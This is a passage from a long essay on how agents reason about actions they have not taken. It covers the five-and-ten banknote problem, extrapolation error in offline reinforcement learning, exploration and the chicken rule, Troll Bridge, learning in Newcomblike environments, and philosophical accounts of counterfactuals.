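Still, the assumptions differ in what could overturn them. A single round with the $10 note would refute "the ten pays nothing", the first-digit model or a starting value of 0. Trying any new denomination could refute the limit of $1.20 per dollar, which let a cautious learner take the $10. These assumptions carry ordinary inductive risks, and the learner can test them by acting.

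Treating the choice as a free input is a different kind of assumption. Consider a predictor that is right nine times in ten, so that the missing kinds of record do turn up. One-boxers then find the large box full nine times in ten, and two-boxers find it full one time in ten:

```
average for one-boxing:   0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0   =  $9
average for two-boxing:   0.9 × 1  + 0.1 × 11  =  $2
two-boxing, compared with one-boxing when the contents are the same:  $1 more
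```

With enough records, an analyst can estimate every number here as precisely as she likes. Overlap holds, so no extrapolation is necessary. One-boxers do better on average, and two-boxers do better for any given contents. Both hypotheses are consistent with these figures. They differ over the estimand, the comparison an agent should act on, and further rounds do not settle that difference.

This objection is strongest when something in the world predicts or copies the agent. The original banknote problem has no predictor or copy, and its payoff is a function of the note. The face-value learner does get its counterfactual from its designer, but the designer was right, and the learner could test the assumption about the $10 and find out if it was wrong. The remaining weakness is that the learner may never run that test.

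### Learners that could not test their extrapolations

In batch, or offline, reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains on a fixed set of records and cannot try actions itself. Early experiments with deep neural networks showed how much extrapolated values could mislead it.

Most such learners use bootstrapping, which means they value an action by adding its immediate reward to their own slightly discounted estimate for the best action in the next situation. Suppose an agent must open a door, which gives no reward, to reach the $5 and $10 notes, and it only takes the $5 in the log. If the learner wrongly values taking the $10 at $40, then with a discount factor of 0.99 it values opening the door at $39.60. The error has spread from an action missing from the log to one the log covers.

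Choosing the action with the highest estimate also favors overestimates, even when the errors average out to zero. Suppose ten untried actions are each worth $5, and each estimate is independently $2 too high or $2 too low with equal chance. The highest estimate is $7 unless all ten are too low, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024, so the learner almost always expects $7 and gets $5. In the five-and-ten problem the agent avoids an action it undervalues, whereas a batch learner tends to pursue actions it overvalues.

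Fujimoto and colleagues tested this in 2018 on a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. They trained DDPG, then a leading algorithm for continuous movements, on three kinds of data, without any contact with the simulator. The first was everything another DDPG agent experienced in a million steps with heavy random noise in its actions. For the second, they trained two agents side by side for a million steps on the same records, though only one controlled the robot. The third was a million steps from an agent that had already mastered the task.

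In all three settings, the batch learner did markedly worse than the agent that gathered the data. The second setting is the most informative, because the two agents used the same algorithm and the same records, yet a large gap remained in every trial. With the expert's data, the batch learner soon chose actions the expert had never taken, because it had extrapolated high values for them, and it failed to learn the task. An agent in control of the robot would have tried the overvalued actions and corrected its estimates, which the batch learner could not do.

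Fujimoto and colleagues also proved that, in a deterministic world, one can evaluate a policy without this error for every possible reward function only if the policy keeps to recorded actions. Their remedy, BCQ, therefore uses a second network to propose actions similar to those in the records, and the learner chooses among them. In every task with the hopping robot and other simulated bodies, BCQ matched or beat the policy that gathered the data. It succeeded by extrapolating as little as possible, so a strict version of it would never pick up the $10. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) extended the result to Atari video games, where a version of BCQ outperformed the existing algorithms, which did worse than the policy that gathered the data.

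### The tandem experiments

If bootstrapping is to blame, we could learn little about extrapolation itself from the experiments. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tried to separate the possible causes. They based their design on a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled their movements. Only the animal in control learned to see adequately.

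In the "tandem" version, an active agent plays a game and a passive agent learns from the same records in the same order. Their networks differ only in their random starting weights. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn what the active one had. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for other actions differed much more. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed, on average, in more than 75 percent of situations. In about 12 of the games, the passive network strongly overestimated some of the values, and the errors grew with training.

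Ostrovski and colleagues then trained the passive agent on the active agent's targets. This removed the overestimation, but the passive agent still failed in all but the easiest games, so bootstrapping had amplified the problem without being its main cause. In a harsher test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original, and trained the copy on data the original kept generating. The copy started with near-optimal play, but its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. Something similar happened when they dropped bootstrapping and fitted the copy to the rewards that had followed each action. The copy predicted those rewards well for the usual actions but still made errors on the unusual ones.

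Extra training on the same records made the passive agent worse, so it was not simply undertrained. The gap shrank substantially when 10 to 20 percent of its records came from its own play, and disappeared at 50 percent.

Two details favour the defenders of extrapolation. First, the failure occurs mainly in flexible, non-linear networks. When the passive agent shared all but the final, linear layer with the active one, it did just as well, and the face-value learner is linear too. Second, Ostrovski and colleagues acknowledge earlier work in which batch learners performed strongly on Atari. They suspect the data explain the difference, because those learners had all 200 million steps of a training run, whereas the tandem agents drew on only the latest million. When they enlarged that store to as much as four million steps, the decline usually came later, but the passive agent still finished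 well behind.

### Extrapolation error in 2026

*SMAC* (2026) calls value-estimation errors the main problem that batch learning methods try to overcome, and lists the usual defences. A designer can keep the policy close to the recorded actions, keep unrecorded actions out of the training targets, or lower the values assigned to unrecorded actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (September 2026) also describes the first defence, regularization toward recorded actions, as common. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the third. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such defences are needed because no new records arrive to correct an error. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the learner's task as a counterfactual question about what would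 happen if the agent took a given action in a given situation.

Pushing the values down has the same drawback as assuming the lowest possible reward, since it would keep the banknote learner on the $5.

*Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to be more selective by sorting unrecorded actions into beneficial and detrimental ones. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to reconstruct data from noise, and judges how unusual an action is by the size of the model's reconstruction errors. Across 10,000 recorded situations, the actions classed as beneficial had clearly higher values than those classed as detrimental. But those values came from the learner's own value network, so the check shows only that two parts of the system are consistent about the untried actions, not what rewards those actions would have produced.

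## Does exploration supply the missing evidence?

If a missing record and a contradictory supposition are the same problem, one remedy should solve both. The obvious candidate is exploration, or deliberately taking actions that do not look best in order to learn their results. The counterpart for proof-searching agents is the chicken rule, under which an agent that can prove it will not take an action immediately takes it. Both rules get the agent the $10 in the plain banknote problem, but both can fail when the payoff depends on why the agent acted.

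### A small chance of taking each note

The simplest form is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent ignores its estimates in a small share of rounds, ε, and tries something else. The greedy learner that valued the $10 note at $3 and stayed on the $5 needs only one such round. It receives $10 and raises its estimate to (3 + 10)/2 = $6.50, which is more than the $5 note can ever pay, so it prefers the $10 from then on. If it still takes the $5 once in a hundred rounds, it averages $9.95.

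The same rule fixes the market-based agent in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The rich trader kept the price of the $10 low with bets that lapsed every day. Once the agent takes the $10 in one round in a hundred, some of those bets stand, and a trader who sold a $1 contract for a cent loses 99 cents. Garrabrant reports that the agent converges to taking the $10 in all but about an ε share of rounds. The agent is a deterministic program, so it explores using pseudorandom numbers, which a program computes but which look random to anyone without the time to repeat the computation.

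Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could prove that the present round is an ordinary one, it could again prove which note it will take, and the spurious proofs would return. A learner could also treat exploring rounds and ordinary rounds as separate cases. Its estimate for "the $10 in an exploring round" would rise to $10 while its estimate for "the $10 in an ordinary round" stayed at $3, so it would take the $5 in every ordinary round. Demski and Garrabrant suggest building exploration into the agent's self-knowledge, so that whenever it is too sure of its action it takes a different one.

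Forced exploration can also be dangerous. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* gives the example of a button that destroys the world, which an agent forced to explore would eventually press. If the agent presses each button once in a hundred rounds on average, the chance that it has not yet pressed this one is 37 percent after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. Demski would rather have the agent experiment only when it expects to gain more from the information than it loses by experimenting. That gives up the guarantee, since Rothschild's seller weighed information in this way and could stop experimenting too soon.

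### The chicken rule

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits the chicken rule to Vladimir Nesov. The agent runs a check before it looks at any payoffs:

```
for each note:
    if there is a proof that the agent does not take this note,
        take this note at once
otherwise, look for proofs of what each note pays,
    and take the one that pays more
```

Suppose there were a proof of P, the false account from the original problem on which the $5 pays 5 and the $10 pays 0. The universe program makes it easy to prove that if the agent outputs 10, the universe pays 10. Together, these prove that the agent does not take the $10, since taking it would pay both 0 and 10. The check finds this proof and the agent takes the $10, which makes P false. Without the rule, a proof of P made P true, and Löb's theorem turned that fact into a proof of P. The rule removes this premise,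 so the theorem no longer applies.

In a sound system, one that proves only truths, the check never succeeds, because the agent would then take a banknote it had proved it would not take. The agent therefore always moves on to the second step, where it finds the genuine proofs and takes the $10. Benson-Tilsen gives his agent an oracle that determines whether a given sentence has a proof, so no search runs out of time.

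Benson-Tilsen also proves a result about agents that know the order in which they search. Such an agent goes through the possible payoffs of each note in a fixed order and keeps the first one it can prove. If its list for the $5 begins with 5 and its list for the $10 begins with 0, it takes the $5. If both lists begin with 10, the highest payoff available, it takes the $10. He proves that, for these simple agents, starting every list with the highest possible payoff is the only order that guarantees the best result, and he treats this as a form of the chicken rule. If the agent could prove that it leaves the $10, it could also prove that the $10 pays whatever comes first on its list. With the maximum listed first, it would then conclude that the $10 pays the maximum and have no reason to leave it.

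High starting estimates do the same job for a greedy learner, which took the $10 in an earlier example once its initial guess was $8 instead of $3. This is a reason to treat the problems as one, since optimism about the untaken action solves both. But the learner's optimism works by leading it to take the $10, which gives it a record it lacked. The proof-searching agent gets no new record. It could already read the payoff of the $10 in the universe program, and the chicken rule only prevents a misleading proof from existing.

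Benson-Tilsen does not find the rule wholly satisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that can edit its own program would keep the rule. The rule also carries over badly to agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version is "take any action that has probability 0", but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal, a positive quantity smaller than any ordinary fraction.

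### A bonus for being predicted to take the $5

Epsilon-exploration fails in Garrabrant's variant of the banknote problem. The agent receives the face value of the note it takes, plus a much larger bonus that depends on how strongly a predictor expects it to take the $5. The predictor knows exactly as much as the agent does, so it cannot tell which rounds are exploratory.

With invented numbers, let the bonus be $100 times the predicted probability of taking the $5, and let the agent take the less favoured note in 1 percent of rounds. The payoffs are then

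```
agent mostly takes the $5 (predicted probability 0.99)
    ordinary $5:          5 + 99  =  $104
    exploratory $10:     10 + 99  =  $109

agent mostly takes the $10 (predicted probability 0.01)
    ordinary $10:        10 +  1  =  $11
    exploratory $5:       5 +  1  =  $6
```

An agent that starts with the $5 earns $5 more when it explores by taking the $10, so it switches. The predictor learns of the change, the bonus shrinks, and the agent ends up with about $11 a round instead of about $104. It does not switch back, because an exploratory $5 now pays less than the $10. The agent has tried both notes many times and recorded every payoff accurately.

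The bonus behaves like a constant during exploration because an unpredictable change of note does not affect the prediction, although a deliberate and lasting change does. Garrabrant finds the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An exploring agent plays against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it. If the agent starts out cooperating, its random defections score higher because the opponent has not foreseen them. The agent learns to defect and the opponent learns to expect this, but the agent still treats the opponent's behaviour as independent of its own.

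A stronger predictor would remove the problem. If it foresaw each exploratory choice, taking the $10 while exploring would pay $10 and taking the $5 would pay $105, so the agent would learn to take the $5. Whether exploration gives the right answer therefore depends on what the predictor can foresee, and the agent's list of notes and payoffs doesn't include that information.

### Two versions of one treatment

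Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the same failure with an applicant for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is a superb judge of character, or can read the applicant's source code, and wants somebody who would not steal even if he could get away with it. Suppose the applicant steals only as a rare, random experiment. The interviewer may not be able to foresee the theft, or may see no point in punishing a single anomaly, so stealing looks profitable in the applicant's records, even though somebody who stole routinely would not get the job.

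In statistical terms, an exploratory action and a deliberate one are two versions of the same treatment. Off-policy evaluation assumes what Tamano calls consistency, which means that in a given case, taking the $10 has the same reward however the action came about. In the bonus problem, the reward is $109 when the agent takes the $10 as a rare experiment and $10 when the agent always takes it.

The inverse-propensity formula shows the damage. Take a log from the agent that mostly takes the $5. The $10 appears in 1 percent of the rounds, so each of its records has weight 1/0.01 = 100 when the target policy is "always take the $10":

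```
estimate for "always take the $10":   0.01 × 100 × 109  =  $109
what that policy would earn:          10 + 0            =  $10
```

Overlap holds because the logging policy gave both notes a positive probability. The estimate is still $99 too high, and more rounds would make it more precise without correcting the error.

An analyst might try to repair this by recording whether each action was exploratory or deliberate. The log would then contain exploratory $10 choices and deliberate $5 choices, but no deliberate $10 choices, so the overlap condition would fail for the action she wants to evaluate. Exploration would give her evidence about taking the $10, but not about taking it deliberately. For the agent, deliberately taking the $10 is again something its program does not output.

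Different versions of an action matter only if something responds to the difference. In the plain banknote problem, the payoff depends only on which note the agent takes, so a $10 taken on a whim is worth the same as a $10 taken on reflection. Garrabrant mentions a trivial difference, that the two may take different amounts of time to compute, which would matter only if somebody rewarded speed.

### Reinforcement learning in Newcomblike environments

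Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) studied what ordinary learning algorithms do in such cases in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Their motivating example is a self-driving car that chooses each day at random between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using and treat it the same either way, so the experiment favours careful driving. But once careful cars are common and people know how they behave, some drivers cut them off. The cars then take longer to arrive and lose part of the safety benefit measured in the experiment.

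They model this with Newcomblike decision processes. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next situation and the reward depend on the current situation and the action. Here they may also depend directly on the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that the agent takes only the large box:

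```
average reward for one-boxing:    10p
average reward for two-boxing:    5 + 10p
```

Two-boxing is better by 5 for every value of *p*. Yet an agent that always one-boxes receives 10 a round, and one that always two-boxes receives 5.

Bell and colleagues consider learners that estimate a value for each action and increasingly favour the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action it takes is a best action given that the agent follows that policy. In Newcomb's problem only "always two-box" is ratifiable, so a learner that keeps exploring can never settle on the policy that earns the most. The bonus problem has the same structure, since taking the $10 pays $5 more than taking the $5 at every predicted probability.

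The result is weaker if the learner does not explore forever. Its estimates then have to be accurate only for the actions it keeps taking, and the actions in its final policy only have to be equally good. Any policy that always takes one action meets this requirement, including "always one-box". A learner that stopped exploring early could therefore keep one-boxing, which is the better policy, while further accurate evidence about two-boxing would lead it to abandon that policy.

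Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a traveller chooses between two cities, and Death waits in the one he expects the traveller to choose. The best policy is to pick each city half the time, which is also the only ratifiable policy. An epsilon-greedy learner always favours one city, so it can't converge to an even mixture. In a different problem with three actions, even a softmax learner, which can mix its actions more smoothly, provably has zero probability of converging.

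Bell and colleagues got mixed results in their experiments. They changed the Damascus problem so that meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, while escaping him is worth 10 in either city. The best policy, and again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two times in three. Softmax learners choose the action they rate highest more often as a "temperature" setting falls. They reliably found the right mixture if the temperature fell slowly enough, in at least 20,000 runs for each cooling speed. The researchers also tested rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the learner's probabilities, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth −10. In five runs with each kind of learner, neither the softmax nor the epsilon-greedy learners settled down, and the epsilon-greedy ones switched between actions in ever longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture that this continues forever.

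The learners in these failures try every action, so they have the evidence that the hospital lacked. They fail because the value of an action changes with the policy that produces it.

### When the agent can tell that it is exploring

The web post *An environment for studying counterfactuals* describes a test case in which exploration takes place but the agent may know about it. The agent receives accurate prior beliefs, including beliefs about its own behaviour, and an observation from which it can infer whether the current round is exploratory. It then predicts the outcome of each action. The environment usually carries out the action with the best predicted outcome, but occasionally carries out another. The agent's score depends on its earnings and on the accuracy of its prediction for the chosen action.

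In a banknote version, also invented, a $5 note and a $10 note lie in two unmarked envelopes, and a message tells the agent which envelope holds the $10 and whether the round is exploratory. An agent that ignores the message can compute every conditional probability, because its prior allows for exploration, but it finds the $10 only half the time and averages $7.50. In an ordinary round, an agent that uses the message learns that it is not exploring, so some action has probability zero and the ratio that should give that action's value is again 0/0. The post says that an agent that ignores its observation does "okay but not great", and offers no better agent.

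This matters for logical inductors because their beliefs develop over time. An agent could use an early stage of its market to decide when to explore, so that a predictor could work out the decision too. But by the time the agent acts, a later stage of the market also reflects the decision, and it again assigns almost no probability to the untaken action.

In the discussion under the post, one commenter calls exploration a hack and says the right theory should rely on the uncertainty an agent naturally has before it finishes thinking. Another asks why, in that case, almost all bandit algorithms explore. The reply is that exploring early in a bandit problem is useful because it produces information for later rounds, whereas in a one-off decision it only makes the counterfactuals well defined. That distinction seems right. Epsilon-exploration both gathers records, which an analyst with a sparse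 log needs, and keeps the probability of each action above zero, which an agent that knows its own program needs.

### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has its own counterexample, Troll Bridge, a puzzle in which crossing for a good reason yields 10, crossing for a bad reason yields −10 and staying yields 0. The web post *Troll Bridge* sets out several versions of the puzzle and credits all of its results to Sam Eisenstat.

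In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system in which the agent searches for proofs, is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever action has the highest provable payoff. It is a design that avoids the false proofs of the five-and-ten problem, but it reasons as follows:

1. Suppose there is a proof that crossing pays −10, and the agent crosses anyway.
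2. Its program crosses only on finding a proof that crossing pays something better, so there is also a proof that crossing pays 10, or that it pays 0.
3. Crossing cannot pay two amounts, so the system proves that the agent does not cross. It can also prove that the agent crosses, by following the program step by step. The system is therefore inconsistent.
4. In that case the troll blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.

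So if "crossing yields −10" has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem it has a proof, and the agent stays where it is. Staying is defensible, because no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so the agent can't prove that the bridge is safe. The objection is to the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

A commenter thought the agent was reasonable not to cross, because crossing would mean it had proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. The reply compares crossing with a chess move. A player working out where a move leads should not assume that he would have to be mad to play it and would therefore play the rest of the game badly. Otherwise he might reject a good move only because he expects to reject it.

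The probabilistic version is more damaging because the agent makes an outright mistake. This agent gives probability 0 to anything it can refute and compares expected payoffs. It also follows a chicken rule, crossing at once if it gives crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge only when that rule was the reason for crossing. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in a thousand that its logic is faulty in this way. Crossing should then be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98. But the Löb argument still works, and the agent values crossing at −10. It would also refuse to cross if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit, because it never weighs the risk.

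The post then connects the chicken rule to random exploration through a series of small changes:

```
if you can prove that you will not take an action, take it
if you give an action probability 0, take it
if you give an action probability below ε, take it
with probability ε, take the action at random
```

Each rule ensures that the agent might take every action. If a troll punishes the first kind of crossing for having a bad reason, it can also punish the last. An agent that explores and also accepts proofs can then follow a version of the same Löb argument and refuse to cross.

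An agent that uses a logical inductor may cross for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löb proof and stops. This is the hardest case for the view that untaken actions are a problem of feedback, because the agent has a long record of deliberate crossings that went well, and a proof about its own program outweighs that record.

### Starting beliefs or logic

An ordinary reinforcement learner, which uses no proofs, can also fail to cross if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the learner crosses as an experiment. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski proposes two tests to distinguish this failure from the real puzzle.

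He asks first whether crossing is impossible whatever the agent believes at the start. For the reinforcement learner it is not. Suppose its starting estimate for crossing is 5 and counts as one past observation. It crosses on purpose, receives 10, and goes on crossing. If it also crosses by accident in one round in 200, its estimate still ends up near 9.9. A learner that starts at −1 crosses only as an experiment, and each attempt ends in an explosion:

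```
starting estimate:        −1
after one explosion:      −5.5
after two:                −7
after three:              −7.75
```

The agent makes a mistake like the greedy learner's when it undervalued the $10, except that here exploration reinforces the mistake. In the logical version, by contrast, the agent's refusal doesn't depend on how likely it thought arithmetic was to be inconsistent.

Demski's other test is whether a problem can defeat every agent and still seem to leave the agent a way out. Suppose the troll punished any crossing by an agent with no record of earlier successful crossings. No learner would get across, because the first success would require a previous one. But the learner would not be foolish to stop trying, and the post on Troll Bridge compares it to someone who keeps his hand out of a fire after being burnt every time. In the logical version, the agent could walk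 across and collect its 10, and refrains only because of its own argument.

The tests suggest that the two problems differ in kind, at least for agents that accept every proof they find. Changing the starting beliefs or adding records of safe crossings helps the learner but not the logical reasoner. Dropping the chicken rule would not help the reasoner either, because it would bring back the false proofs of the five-and-ten problem, which are much more common according to *Troll Bridge*.

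### Varying the policy

Whether an exploratory $10 counts as evidence about a deliberate one is partly an empirical question. An experimenter can change how often the agent takes each note, let any predictor adjust, and see whether the payoff of the $10 changes. With the invented bonus from before:

```
probability of taking the $5           0.99     0.50     0.01
the $10 pays, in the plain problem      $10      $10      $10
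the $10 pays, with the bonus           $109      $60      $11
```

If the payoff stays level, as in the plain problem, nothing in the environment responds to the policy at these rates, and records from exploration can stand in for records of deliberate choice. If it slopes, the learner needs a value for each policy instead of each action. "Always take the $5" is worth $105 and "always take the $10" is worth $10, so a learner that compared whole policies would take the $5. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on such learners, which converge to the best policy among those they consider. They add that learning a function from policies to values would in principle avoid the failures they found, though nobody yet knows how practical this is.

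The test needs many rounds and a predictor that has time to adjust, so it is no use for a decision that comes up only once. A trial period is also itself an experiment, so the test would fail against a predictor that rewards experiments but not settled intentions, as in Eisenstat's defence of the agent that one-boxes only to gather information. Nor can the test help the inductor-based agent at Troll Bridge, whose records already show that deliberate crossing is safe. That agent needs a rule for when a proof about its own action may override what it has seen, and more crossings won't provide one.

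## What happens when a learner can predict its own action

The inductor-based agent at Troll Bridge starts as a learner with good records and ends as an agent with a proof about itself. Any learner that gets better at prediction may change in the same way, because it can also learn to predict its own next action. An action missing from its records could then gradually become an action with probability zero, which is the problem that stops the deterministic agent.

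### A feature that gives the choice away

Suppose a learner's log holds a feature *x*, an action *A* and a reward for each round, and *x* and *A* are always 0 or 1. In every record *A* equals *x*. The reward is 2 when both are 1 and 0 when both are 0. The learner fits a weighted sum:

```
predicted reward = αx + βA
```

Any α and β that add up to 2 fit every record perfectly. But to choose well when *x* is 1, the learner needs to know what it would get for *A* = 0, and the model's prediction for that case is α:

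```
  α     β      x = 1, A = 1     x = 1, A = 0
  2     0            2                2
  1     1            2                1
  0     2            2                0
  3    −1            2                3
```

A standard fitting procedure that starts both weights at 0 and adjusts them in small steps ends with both at 1. This result depends on the units of *x*. If the log recorded *x* as 10 instead of 1, the same procedure would end with weights of about 0.2 and 0.02, and the predicted reward for acting otherwise would rise from 1 to about 1.98.

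How bad the gap is depends on what *x* stands for, which cannot be determined from the log. If *x* is a thermometer reading that the old rule happened to follow, the learner can fill the gap by ignoring the thermometer for a round. If *x* is a reliable prediction of the learner's action, the learner cannot fill the gap, because settling on 0 makes *x* equal 0. If *x* is the output of the learner's own program, "*x* is 1 and *A* is 0" is a contradiction.

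When *x* is a prediction, the learner can also get stuck. With weights of 3 on *x* and −1 on *A*, it expects choosing *A* = 1 to lower its reward by 1, whatever *x* is, so it always chooses 0. The prediction is then always 0, and the learner receives 0, as it expected. It has records of receiving 2 when it chose *A* = 1, but it attributes those rewards to *x*.

One remedy is to drop *x* and model the reward as a function of *A* alone. The learner then expects 2 for *A* = 1 and 0 for *A* = 0, and chooses well. But dropping *x* means assuming that *x* would change along with the action. If *x* were the thermometer and the reward depended only on the weather, a learner that dropped *x* would mistake the effect of the weather for an effect of the action.

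Soares and Fallenstein's Evidential Blackmail problem shows what a wrong decision can cost. A trading agent gives a 0.4 percent chance to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether there is a scandal, and who can predict the agent perfectly, may send it a demand for $100 million. She sends it only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Among agents that receive the demand, paying and the absence of a scandal always go together, as *A* and *x* did:

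```
pays, no scandal         loses 100     occurs
refuses, scandal         loses 150     occurs
refuses, no scandal      loses 0       never occurs
pays, scandal            loses 250     never occurs
```

An agent that compares only the cases that occur will pay, since $100 million is less than $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein consider this a mistake, because paying costs $100 million and has no effect on the scandal. The researcher can also foresee that such an agent will pay, so she demands money whenever there is no scandal. The philosopher Ellery Eells had argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge would usually avoid this kind of error. Soares and Fallenstein present this problem as a case his argument does not cover.

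A learner's predictions of its own actions are seldom perfect at first. Suppose that *x* is 1 in half the rounds, that rewards vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and that the prediction fails in a small random share of rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the typical error in the estimate of β is:

```
prediction fails in      10%     1%     0.1%    0.01%    no rounds
typical error in β       0.03    0.1    0.3     1        no estimate
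```

The better a learner predicts its own action, the less evidence it has about the alternatives, and a deterministic agent has none. This holds only if the prediction errors are random.

### Keeping some doubt about oneself

An agent can avoid the last column by never becoming certain of its own action. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, divides an agent into an "epistemic system", Emma, who forms beliefs, and a "decision system", Dan, who acts. Hoang assumes imperfect knowledge, meaning that Emma gives every possible decision a probability above zero, so she never has to condition on an impossible one. He thinks this is realistic because Dan may have changed slightly in the seconds since she inspected him.

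Doubt gives every option a value but does not ensure a good choice. Suppose Dan must pick one of two boxes, and Emma thinks he will pick the first with probability 0.7. A predictor with Emma's information puts the money in a box that she thinks Dan has at most an even chance of picking. Emma knows this, so she expects the money to be in the second box and thinks Dan will miss it with probability 0.7. Hoang proves that with *n* boxes, Emma must give Dan a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* of choosing badly, which is 0.9 for ten boxes.

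Soares and Fallenstein's cosmic-ray example is a more serious objection. Suppose an agent takes the $10 only if a cosmic ray has damaged it, which has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and the damage would cost $20 to repair. Conditional on taking the $10, the agent loses $10 overall, so it keeps taking the $5. The result would be the same if the chance were one in a thousand.

A hospital could face the same difficulty. Suppose the only late stroke patients in its registry who received the clot-dissolving drug got it because staff mixed up their files. Overlap would hold, but a ward that mixes up files may make other mistakes too, so these patients' outcomes would be weak evidence of the drug's effect. For the learner, the rounds in which its self-prediction fails may also be the rounds in which something has gone wrong, and a longer log would then only give it a more precise estimate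 of the wrong quantity. The same objection applies to Hoang's reason for doubt, that Dan may have changed since Emma looked. Under forced exploration, the doubt has a harmless source, but the agent can still be misled when the payoff depends on why it acted.

### Refusing to predict oneself

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn proposed that an agent that is still deliberating should assign no probabilities to the options it is choosing among. Yang Liu and Huw Price have since defended a version of this idea.

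A common argument against assigning probabilities to one's own actions concerns betting. Bayesians often measure a person's probability for an event by the odds at which she would bet on it. But if someone offers a woman $100 to take a $5 note, she will take it and collect. Because she controls whether she wins, the odds she accepts reflect what she prefers to do and don't measure what she expected beforehand. An agent without probabilities for its own actions can't divide by zero when it conditions on one of them, because it never assigns an action probability zero.

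James Joyce and Alan Hájek object that people do predict their own choices while they are making them. A man who has ordered the fish every Friday for ten years may think, while still reading the menu, that he will probably order it again. Some decisions require such a prediction. The traveller in Death in Damascus has to consider which city he is likely to choose, because that is his evidence about where Death is waiting.

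Refusing to predict its own action is even harder for a program that may have copies. Suppose an agent knows that another program is an exact copy of it in the same situation. If it gives a probability of 0.9 to the copy taking the $5, it has given the same probability to taking the $5 itself. To avoid predicting its own action, it would also have to avoid predicting the copy's action, a predictor's forecast, and anything else that reveals its choice. In the regression, this means dropping *x* and every other feature that carries the same information.

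A milder rule would let the agent predict itself but keep the prediction out of its choice. Some formal agents work this way.

### Choosing otherwise under deterministic laws

People weigh what would happen if they acted differently, even though the world may be deterministic. If it is, the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe together settle every choice. Asking what would have happened if someone who stayed at home had gone out then seems to require changing the laws or the past. David Lewis allowed a small breach of the laws shortly before the choice. The alternative is to keep the laws and change the past all the way back.

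J. Dmitri Gallow (2023) tries to avoid both. Wolfgang Schwarz sets out his account, and criticises it, in the web post *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. Suppose a woman declines a bet that pays only if the actual laws of nature break. Let *B* be 1 if she bets, *M* be 1 if a law breaks, and *W* be 1 if she wins:

```
W = B × M
```

To find out what would have happened if she had bet, Gallow sets *B* to 1 and leaves *M* at its actual value of 0. She would have lost, and no law would have been broken. A similar model shows that she would also have lost a bet that the universe began differently. Gallow doesn't allow these two results to be combined, which would seem to describe an impossible world with the same laws, the same beginning and a different choice. His models require every combination of their variables' values to be possible, and unbroken laws and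 the actual beginning rule out *B* = 1. No model can therefore include variables for the laws, the beginning and the bet together, so the theory doesn't determine whether the laws and the beginning would both have been the same.

The choice, the laws and the initial state constrain one another as strictly as *A* and *x* did in the regression. In effect, Gallow leaves one of the three out of each model.

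Schwarz doubts that this is a sound guide to choice. Suppose someone offers the woman $1 if no law breaks, with a loss of $1 if one does. Gallow's theory says that she should accept. It also says that she should accept the same terms on the universe having begun as it did. But it does not say what she should do if someone offers both bets as a single deal, because no model covers it. (The payoffs in the post's combined deal do not quite match the two small bets, but the argument needs only that the deal be their sum.)

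The results also depend on how detailed the model's variables are. In another of Schwarz's examples, the laws contain a number that could have been 0 or 1, and someone declines to bet that a certain past event never happened. If the model's variable for the laws records their general form but not the number, Gallow's method implies that the event would not have happened if the person had bet.

Schwarz also objects that Gallow has to count some worlds where a law breaks as being as close to the actual world as it is to itself. Gallow replies in the comments that a stricter standard would make every variable a cause of any variable that takes a special value only in the actual world.

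In *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, Fernandes evaluates "if *A* had happened" by rewinding to the latest time when the choice was still open, meaning that *A* and its absence were both reasonably probable, ideally at about 0.5 each. She then asks how probable the outcome was at that time, given *A*. These probabilities are objective chances, which she thinks physical theories supply even when the laws are deterministic. For example, suppose your friend Clare meets you at a café as planned. If she hadn't come, you would probably have received a text explaining why, because the most likely reason for her to miss the meeting was a mishap on the journey.

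This proposal works well for the cosmic ray problem. Suppose the agent's designer could easily have installed a different program, so that at that time the machine had a 0.5 chance of taking the $10. Conditional on its taking the $10, the machine is almost certainly a sound one running the other program, and the note is worth $10. Tamano's method similarly goes back to a time when patients excluded by a guideline resembled others who later received the treatment. Both methods take their evidence about the missing action from cases that shared a past with the one in question.

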